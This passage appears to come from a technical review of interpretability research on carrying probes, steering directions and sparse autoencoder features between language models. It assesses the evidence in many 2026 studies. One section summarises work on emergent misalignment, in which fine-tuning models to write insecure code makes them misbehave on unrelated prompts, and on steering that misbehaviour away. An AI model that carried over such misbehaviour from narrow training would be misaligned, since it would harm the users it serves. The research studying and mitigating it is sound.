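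The bound becomes uninformative when κ √(1 − c²) reaches 1. Average coverage for the ARC direction was 0.58 with general questions, so the bound is informative only if κ is below about 1.2. Adding task texts raised average coverage to 0.83 and the limit on κ to about 1.8.

Proposition 1 assumes, but does not prove, that the models correspond linearly. The coverage score depends only on the source's representations, so for a fixed λ it would be the same even if the target's representations were random numbers. A high score therefore means that the map has relevant data, but not that there is a relation for it to learn.

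Armstrong and colleagues tested for linearity separately. Halfway through the models, a flexible nonlinear map raised the average held-out R² only from 0.47 to 0.53. Maps fitted on small groups of similar texts also predicted no better than one map for all texts. These results suggest that any curvature is mild, but about half of the variance remains unexplained. The proposition treats that remainder as noise, but it could also come from a relation too complicated to detect with a few thousand texts.

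Across thousands of runs, the rank correlation between coverage and success was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. Coverage mainly distinguished texts that were good for fitting a map from texts that were bad for it. For a given set of texts, it usually did not show which pairs of models would do well. Coverage is also hard to compare across tasks, since the general map covered the ARC and TruthfulQA directions about equally (0.58 and 0.64) but recovered 16% for ARC and 77% for TruthfulQA.

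To choose between source models, Armstrong and colleagues inserted each source's mapped representations into the target on ordinary questions and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Pairs with smaller changes tended to have better recovery on both question sets.

Poor coverage might also explain why some vectors transferred badly in Chen and colleagues' experiments on steering by language. In the smaller of two Gemma models, the model's own steering vectors for Bulgarian and Czech succeeded 31% and 42% of the time, but vectors carried from the larger model succeeded only 1% and 2%. Languages more common in a sample of web text transferred better. A map fitted mostly on English would have little data about the directions that matter for Bulgarian.

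### Why high recovery does not identify a shared variable

Even with a recovery of 98%, the two models may distinguish true answers from false ones by different variables. The map could connect different cues that coincide in the fitting texts, as colour and digit did in the stitching experiments.

Suppose one model represents whether a film review uses enthusiastic words, and another represents whether it recommends the film. These two features agree in most reviews, so a map fitted on reviews sends the first model's sentiment direction to the second model's, and a probe carried over by this map works on new reviews of the same kind. Only unusual reviews, such as a recommendation in flat language, would reveal that the two models represent different features.

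Adding task texts to the data used to fit the map therefore makes a carried probe or steering direction more useful, but makes its success weaker evidence of a shared variable. Results without task texts are stronger evidence. The sentiment probe came from film reviews, yet it reached 88.6% when the additional fitting texts were Yelp reviews. The general map recovered 77% on TruthfulQA, although it was fitted without any candidate answers. These results are harder to explain by cues that happen to coincide in one dataset.

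Even so, the shared variable might be caution rather than truth. If true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be worded more cautiously than false ones, both models could represent caution, and the direction would transfer just as well. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test the direction on cautiously worded falsehoods and confidently worded truths.

### When a map fails on a new subject

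Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, found that maps between models fail when the subject matter changes. They paired each of five larger "teacher" models with each of four smaller "students" and fitted each map on 200 questions. The table gives the average held-out R² over the 20 pairs.

| Map fitted on | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
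| TruthfulQA | 0.34 | −3.83 |
| Maths problems | −1.73 | 0.26 |

Every pair showed this pattern, and they concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces. Negative R² values do not establish that, because a constant error can produce them. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 on maths problems, and a map predicts all of its variation correctly but is always too high by 2. The squared error is then four times the variance, so R² is −3. The map would still carry every direction perfectly, because the constant error cancels when we subtract one representation from another.

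In the later study of eleven models, Armstrong and colleagues found the same kind of failure and offered a simpler explanation, which is that the maps were extrapolating beyond the subjects they were fitted on. Maps fitted on one of nine subjects had an average R² of 0.48 on that subject and −1.94 on the others. But a single map fitted on all nine subjects reached 0.47, so the subjects don't require incompatible maps.

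However, this does not show that one relation holds for all text, because a single matrix can store a separate relation for each subject if different subjects vary along different directions. A map fitted on eight subjects scored −0.62 on the ninth, so the relation on those eight did not determine the relation on the ninth. The two models may still share variables within each subject, but a researcher needs texts from a given subject to find the correspondence there.

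*Thinking in Different Spaces* also tested whether the maps could correct a student's mistakes. For questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student did not, the researchers blended the teacher's mapped representation into the student's while the student wrote its answer. At the best setting for each pair, this corrected about 25% of the mistakes on average, on both TruthfulQA and maths problems. A higher R² did not predict more corrections (the correlation was −0.07).

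The corrections are weak evidence of transfer. The student had already failed every question in the test, so any disturbance could only raise its score, and choosing the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths raises it further. Steering with a vector of the same size from an unrelated question would be a useful comparison.

In the same study, rotation-only maps had an R² of −0.56 on TruthfulQA and −1.29 on maths problems. A rotation can carry directions well despite a negative R², so these scores don't necessarily conflict with the good results for rotations in Sadeghi and Becker's probing tests. When a relation is noisy, good predictions stay close to the average, but a rotation can't shrink its predictions. For example, if two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.4, using one unchanged to predict the other gives an R² of −0.2. Multiplying it by 0.4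 first raises the R² to 0.16 without changing the direction.

### When random pushes work as well

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) found that steering directions carried between models had no more effect than random pushes of the same size. Syed studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated tasks. After such training, four small models from different families often put code into their answers to ordinary questions. Syed counted these answers over 115 prompts.

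For each model, Syed computed the change in average representation from before to after the training. Subtracting this direction reduced the number of answers with code by 21 to 51. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect in three of the four models, and in the fourth, Gemma, the result depended on the random draw. Syed then used ridge maps to carry the directions between models. Six of the twelve carried directions also reduced the number of answers with code, by 13 to 46, but random or orthogonal directions of the same length did about as well.

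Syed suggests that the target models were sensitive to any disturbance in that region of their activations. The size of the push may be part of the reason. Random directions had almost no effect when Syed matched their size to a model's own direction, but a large effect when matched to a carried one, so the carried directions were probably longer. The maps also had little data, since Syed used the same 115 prompts throughout and each model's representation has more than a thousand numbers.

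Given this result, the successful steering is not evidence that the models share a misalignment variable. They may still share one, because a poorly determined map could miss a real correspondence.

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Agarwal (2026) also carried concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models and counted how often steering had an effect. Carried directions succeeded in 71.0% of cases, the target model's own directions in 68.0% and the baseline in 65.7%. The target's own directions did only slightly better than the baseline, so there was little effect to transfer. The difference between carried directions and the target's own was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

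Armstrong and colleagues' formula would give a recovery of 5.3 / 2.3, or 230%. This is high mainly because the target's own directions barely beat the baseline. When a model's own directions have so little effect, the success or failure of a carried direction is weak evidence about whether two models share a concept.

### Information that transfers but may not be used

A probe can work in two models even if neither model uses the information the probe detects. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether that model would solve a reasoning problem, then applied the probes to other models. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time. Shuffling the labels gave 55%, and always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9%.

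Usama and Chang then removed the part of the representation that the probes relied on. This changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test. In six of the smaller models, disabling the single most influential attention head changed 20% to 63% of the answers tested, so an intervention could change them. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

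The transfer was small, about three points better than always guessing the most common outcome. Removing this information had little effect, which is also unsurprising. A model could encode a problem's difficulty without this affecting its answer, and it could store the same information in directions that the researchers did not remove. The experiment shows why a transferable probe alone does not establish a shared mechanism, but it does not show that shared information is generally unused. Armstrong and colleagues' correctness direction instead concerns which of several answers is right, and they did not use it for steering.

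Usama and Chang also found that CKA similarity between models fell from an average of 0.875 in the layers before their probe could predict success to 0.274 in the layers after. Armstrong and colleagues found a much smaller decline on ordinary questions, from 0.87 a quarter of the way through the network to 0.76 at the last layer. The best layer for carrying a direction between models may therefore depend on the texts.

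*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared how well one model's translated representations can be read with how well another model can use them when they are inserted into it. The translator was a small nonlinear network, so the experiment does not test linear maps. For three pairs of ordinary language models, the translated representation of a question was closest to the target model's representation of the same question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance among 20 questions. With FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions, the result was no better than chance.

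Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated representation after the prompt "Answer:" and had the target model generate 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the new text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, compared with none when the inserted representation came from the wrong question (p = 0.047). The 30 trials used only ten questions, three times each, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

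Both pairs that targeted Mistral-7B failed in every trial, even though their translated representations had matched the right question just as often. One explanation is that Mistral represents the same information but does not use it at that position. Another is that this way of inserting a representation doesn't work in Mistral, whatever the source. Inserting Mistral's own representation of the question would help distinguish these explanations, because if that failed too, the problem would be the insertion method rather than the translation.

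## Carrying sparse autoencoder features between language models

A linear map between two models maps any direction in one to a direction in the other, whether or not the direction means anything. Treating the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as units of a model's representation is a stronger claim, because it singles out thousands of particular directions. Before asking whether two models share these units, we have to ask whether sparsity determines a unique set of them in one model.

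### How sparsity chooses directions

An SAE's *encoder* multiplies a representation by a matrix, adds an offset and sets most of the resulting values to zero, leaving a short list of active features and their strengths. The common *TopK* design keeps only the k largest values. The *decoder* multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to approximate the original representation.

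Accurate reconstruction alone does not determine the directions. If D is the matrix of directions and z the list of strengths, we can replace D with DM and z with M⁻¹z for any invertible M, and the reconstruction Dz stays the same. But M⁻¹z usually has few zeros, so sparsity excludes most of these alternatives.

Suppose a model represents texts about sport as multiples of (1, 0) and texts about cookery as multiples of (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs one active feature per text. The coordinate axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reconstruct every text, but each cookery text then needs two active features. Requiring one active feature per text leaves only the first dictionary, up to order and scale. If we add texts about politics as multiples of (0, 1), the dictionary has three directions in two dimensions. Independent component analysis can't find all three, because it never finds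 more axes than there are dimensions.

A linear map between models preserves this structure. If the second model multiplies every representation by [[2, 1], [0, 1]], the three directions become (2, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 1), and each text can still be represented with just one of them. So if the sparse dictionary is unique in one model, it is unique in every linearly equivalent model, and the map carries one dictionary to the other. The dictionaries of trained SAEs may not correspond in this way, because SAEs minimise squared error, which changes when the map stretches the space.

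### When a sparse dictionary is unique

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) applies a theorem that Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015. The theorem assumes the *spark condition*, under which two different lists of strengths, each with at most k non-zero entries, never produce the same vector. Equivalently, any 2k directions must be linearly independent. The three topics meet the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because (1, 1) could be a cookery text or an equal mixture of sport and politics.

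Suppose two dictionaries of the same size both meet the condition and both reconstruct the data exactly with at most k active features. If the data contain enough different combinations of features, the dictionaries must be the same, up to order and scale. For a dictionary of F directions, the theorem guarantees that some set of

k × (number of ways to choose k directions from F)²

examples is enough. With 16,384 directions and 64 active at a time, that is about 10³⁶³ examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, with 16 true directions and 3 active at a time, the formula gives 940,800. TopK SAEs trained on 50,000 examples still found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones.

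SAEs trained on language models meet only some of the theorem's conditions. A TopK SAE is exactly sparse by design, but its reconstructions are inexact, typically leaving about a tenth of the variance unexplained. Researchers can test whether the encoder recovers the strengths from a decoded vector, but not whether the data contain enough combinations, because that depends on the unknown true features. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between SAEs on real models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a case of the theorem. The theorem also applies only to perfect solutions and does not guarantee that training will find one.

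Agreement between SAEs also depends on how many features they have. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 true directions, the best matches to the true directions had an average similarity of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. Two SAEs can disagree even when both have found the true directions, because with spare capacity several learned features can match one true direction well, and different runs keep different ones. With 80 features for 800 directions, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many directions a language model has.

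### Training an SAE twice on the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The proportion of shared features was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

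Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. In their 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima. They regard SAE features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as the list of features the model uses.

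Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder vectors, and their SAEs had half as many features. The table compares SAE designs with similar numbers of active features. A *stable* feature reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and an *unstable* one in at most 5%.

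| SAE design | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design reconstructs the activations least accurately. Longer training helped the TopK SAEs, but about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. In Song and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, TopK recovered the true directions better than the ReLU design (0.97 against 0.63), so results on small synthetic dictionaries may not hold for language models.

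Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features have less effect on the model. They fire less often, and many respond to fragments of words. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. As a group, though, the unstable features from different runs span similar subspaces. The researchers suggest that each run learns different directions within roughly the same subspace.

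They reproduced this in a simulation with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The spark condition explains why, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent and many combinations of the 20 therefore produce the same vector. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because its unstable features span about 60% of the dimensions, and subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance.

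Most of the stable features disappeared when the procedure was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, but automatically generated explanations of that model's features could still score highly. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned than a convincing explanation is.

### A random rotation between training runs

Retraining the language model also changes the space in which an SAE works. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* and in a LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, that the same features recur after retraining, up to a random rotation. McCann studied nine copies of Pythia-70M, trained from different seeds, and a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets.

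An SAE trained on activations from one run failed to reconstruct those from another, and at most layers of Pythia it did worse than always predicting the average. McCann then used orthogonal Procrustes to fit a rotation between the two runs. The same SAE explained 98% to 99% of the variance in the rotated activations for the small model and 85% to 99% for Pythia.

This recovery is weak evidence of shared features. McCann also ran the small model's SAE on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE explained 94% to 98% of their variance. These vectors have no structure beyond their mean and covariance, so a rotation could achieve most of the recovery by lining up the directions of high and low variance.

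McCann's comparison of when features fire is more informative. After the rotation, a feature's activations on the same text in two Pythia models had an average correlation of 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, compared with less than 0.08 before it. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. These features tend to fire on the same texts in both models, but random directions should also give correlated activations if the rotation aligns the two spaces reasonably well, so an SAE with random directions would be a useful control. The test also applies the first model's SAE to both models, so it can't show that an SAE trained on the second model would learn the same directions.

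McCann trained separate SAEs on the Pythia models and reports that their unrotated decoder vectors match with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. McCann concludes that the decoders agree and only the encoders are misaligned. This agreement is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, because decoder vectors have to rotate along with the activations they reconstruct. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a randomly rotated vector among 4,096 others would have a similarity of only about 0.16. One explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and changed little during training. McCann does not say whether they did, but Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

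The claim that the rotation is uniformly random is also stronger than the evidence. For Pythia, the average distance between the fitted rotation and the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with a prediction of 32.00, and the eigenvalues were spread around the unit circle as expected. But a matrix that shifts each coordinate by one place also has a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann rules out this alternative by showing that the rotation is not close to any reordering of coordinates, but other structured rotations could pass the same tests.

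McCann's steering tests are also inconclusive. Unrotated steering directions changed the other Pythia models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this an inverted effect, but the measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so it shows only that the predictions changed more, not that they changed in the opposite direction. McCann predicts that rotating the directions first would fix the problem, but did not test this.

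Together, the experiments support the claim that training runs share a geometry, with some agreement in when features fire. To show that the features themselves recur, a researcher would need to train SAEs on both models from different starting weights, rotate one set of decoder vectors and match the two sets.

### Comparing separately trained SAEs

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) comes closer to that test. Lan, Torr and colleagues ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They then used two scores that ignore rotation to compare how the paired decoder vectors are arranged in each model. One is a version of CCA that first discards low-variance directions. The other, *representational similarity analysis*, measures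 whether features far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

The comparison covered eight pairs of models, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. In the middle layers, each pair's features were arranged more similarly than in a baseline that paired features at random.

For groups of features about one subject, such as emotions, Lan and colleagues used two baselines. The first compared random groups of the same size. The second kept the same groups but shuffled the pairs within them, so a feature for rage might be paired with one for joy. The second is harder to beat because the shuffled features still share a subject. A score above it means that both the subject's boundaries and the arrangement of features within it are similar across the models.

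These results apply only to the features that Lan and colleagues kept. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each feature most strongly. For the main results, they also removed cases where several features had the same partner. The first of these filters raised the scores considerably. Similar arrangements among the remaining pairs are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that most features have no close partner. They could also follow from a linear map between the models. If two features fire on the same texts and the map relates the models' representations of those texts, it should roughly relate the features' decoder vectors too.

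### Moving an SAE to a larger model

Chen and colleagues used the pair of affine maps described in the previous section to carry whole SAEs from a smaller model to a larger one. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger model whose activations correlated best with that layer's.

To apply the small model's SAE to the large model, they map the large model's representation down, run the SAE and map the reconstruction back up. All the added steps are affine, so they can be absorbed into the SAE's weights. With vectors as rows, let P↓ and b↓ be the matrix and offset of the downward map, and P↑ and b↑ those of the upward map. The new SAE has

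encoder P↓W_e, with offset b↓W_e + b_e
decoder W_d P↑, with offset b_d P↑ + b↑,

where W_e, b_e, W_d and b_d are the original weights and offsets. An encoder vector works like a probe and a decoder vector like a steering direction, so each half follows its own rule from the previous section.

The table shows the original SAE's performance on the small model and the carried SAE's on the large one. The loss columns give the rise in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real representation.

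| Pair | Variance unexplained, original | Variance unexplained, carried | Added loss, original | Added loss, carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The carried SAEs did better than random ones but much worse than an SAE trained on the large model. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller model's lower dimension, which confines a carried SAE to a subspace of the larger model, but that can't be the main reason for the added loss in Pythia and GPT-2. Mapping the large model's representation down and back up without an SAE imposes the same limit, yet it added only 0.15 to Pythia's loss and 0.04 to GPT-2's. The two maps may learn to store extra information in directions that the small model hardly uses, and an SAE trained on that model would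 discard it. For Gemma, the round trip added 0.30. Adding the SAE's original 0.50 nearly accounts for the carried SAE's 0.85.

A carried SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia, it reached about 90% of variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than an SAE trained from random weights. This figure includes the computation for the maps, which is about 1% of that needed to train an SAE, but leaves out the small model's SAE. Training that SAE takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the large model's SAE, so the method saves computation only if researchers want both. Starting from a carried SAE also makes later comparisons between the two SAEs harder to interpret. An SAE's features depend on its starting weights, so any features the two share may have come from the initialisation.

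### Which features transfer

Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the structure but changing the content. They called a feature *structural* if it fired on the original and all five rewrites, and *semantic* otherwise. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and a feature for food would be semantic. They then measured the correlation between each feature's contribution to the next-token prediction before and after transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

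Larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings while representing the basic structure of language much as smaller models do. How often features fire could also explain part of the difference. A feature that fires on nearly every sentence counts as structural regardless of what it responds to, and the map is fitted with more data on directions that vary often.

The same maps carried probes built from a few SAE features between the Pythia models. Without retraining, the transferred probes did much better than random features on most of eight classification datasets. They did poorly on tasks about programming languages and human languages until the researchers retrained them on the larger model.

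Chen and colleagues also steered the Gemma models to reply in 20 European languages. The smaller model's own steering directions worked in 54% of trials on average, and carried ones worked in 29%. In the larger model, the averages were 32% and 22%, but results varied widely by language. For Greek, the larger model's own direction worked 87% of the time and the carried one 4%, while for French the figures were 9% and 69%. The larger model must therefore have a usable direction for French that the standard method missed. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

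The models in all of these pairs come from a single family and learned from similar data. They also share a tokenizer, so Chen and colleagues could match representations token by token. The results show that a difference in size alone does not prevent features from transferring, but they do not show whether features would transfer between models from different laboratories.

### Labelling a new model from an existing dictionary

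*Atlas-Alignment* extends the idea to different model families. Its reference is a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 labelled features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. The method runs the same texts through Gemma and a new model, such as Llama or Qwen, and keeps each feature's highest value in each text. This avoids having to match different tokenizers, but it discards where in the text a feature fired. A fitted matrix then describes every neuron or coordinate of the new model as a mixture of the labelled features. To find a concept, the researcher picks the relevant labels and looks for the neurons whose mixtures are most similar.

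The table compares five ways of fitting the matrix at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The first test uses average precision to measure how highly the translated direction ranks texts that activate the original Gemma feature. The second measures how well a particular neuron can be identified from texts that activate it, and a score of 1 means the right neuron always ranks first. The third measures how much steering raises the share of outputs about the chosen concept, where 100 means all outputs.

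| Method | Ranking texts | Finding a neuron | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.1 |
| Covariance | 0.23 | 0.16 | 19.8 |
| Correlation | 0.23 | 0.25 | 30.5 |
| Linear regression | 0.17 | 0.03 | 5.2 |
| Semantic Lens, a method from image research | 0.18 | 0.80 | 7.5 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.49 | 0.97 | 42.6 |

Procrustes also did best in nearly every other comparison, although covariance and correlation gave slightly better steering at layer 12. Regression may do badly because many of the 16,384 features occur in the same texts, which makes their individual weights unstable. Procrustes assigns orthogonal mixtures of labels to different neurons, so no two neurons can have the same combination. This probably helps in the neuron test. That test included only 454 neurons whose descriptions had passed a reliability check.

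Successful steering across families is evidence that a concept in Gemma has a usable counterpart in Llama. It does not show that Llama has the same dictionary of features, because the matrix assigns a direction to every label, even when Llama lacks the concept. The labels also come from one SAE, and training with another seed might have produced different features. Researchers could train several more SAEs on Gemma from different seeds, measure how often each labelled feature reappears, and report that frequency with the label when carrying the label to other models.
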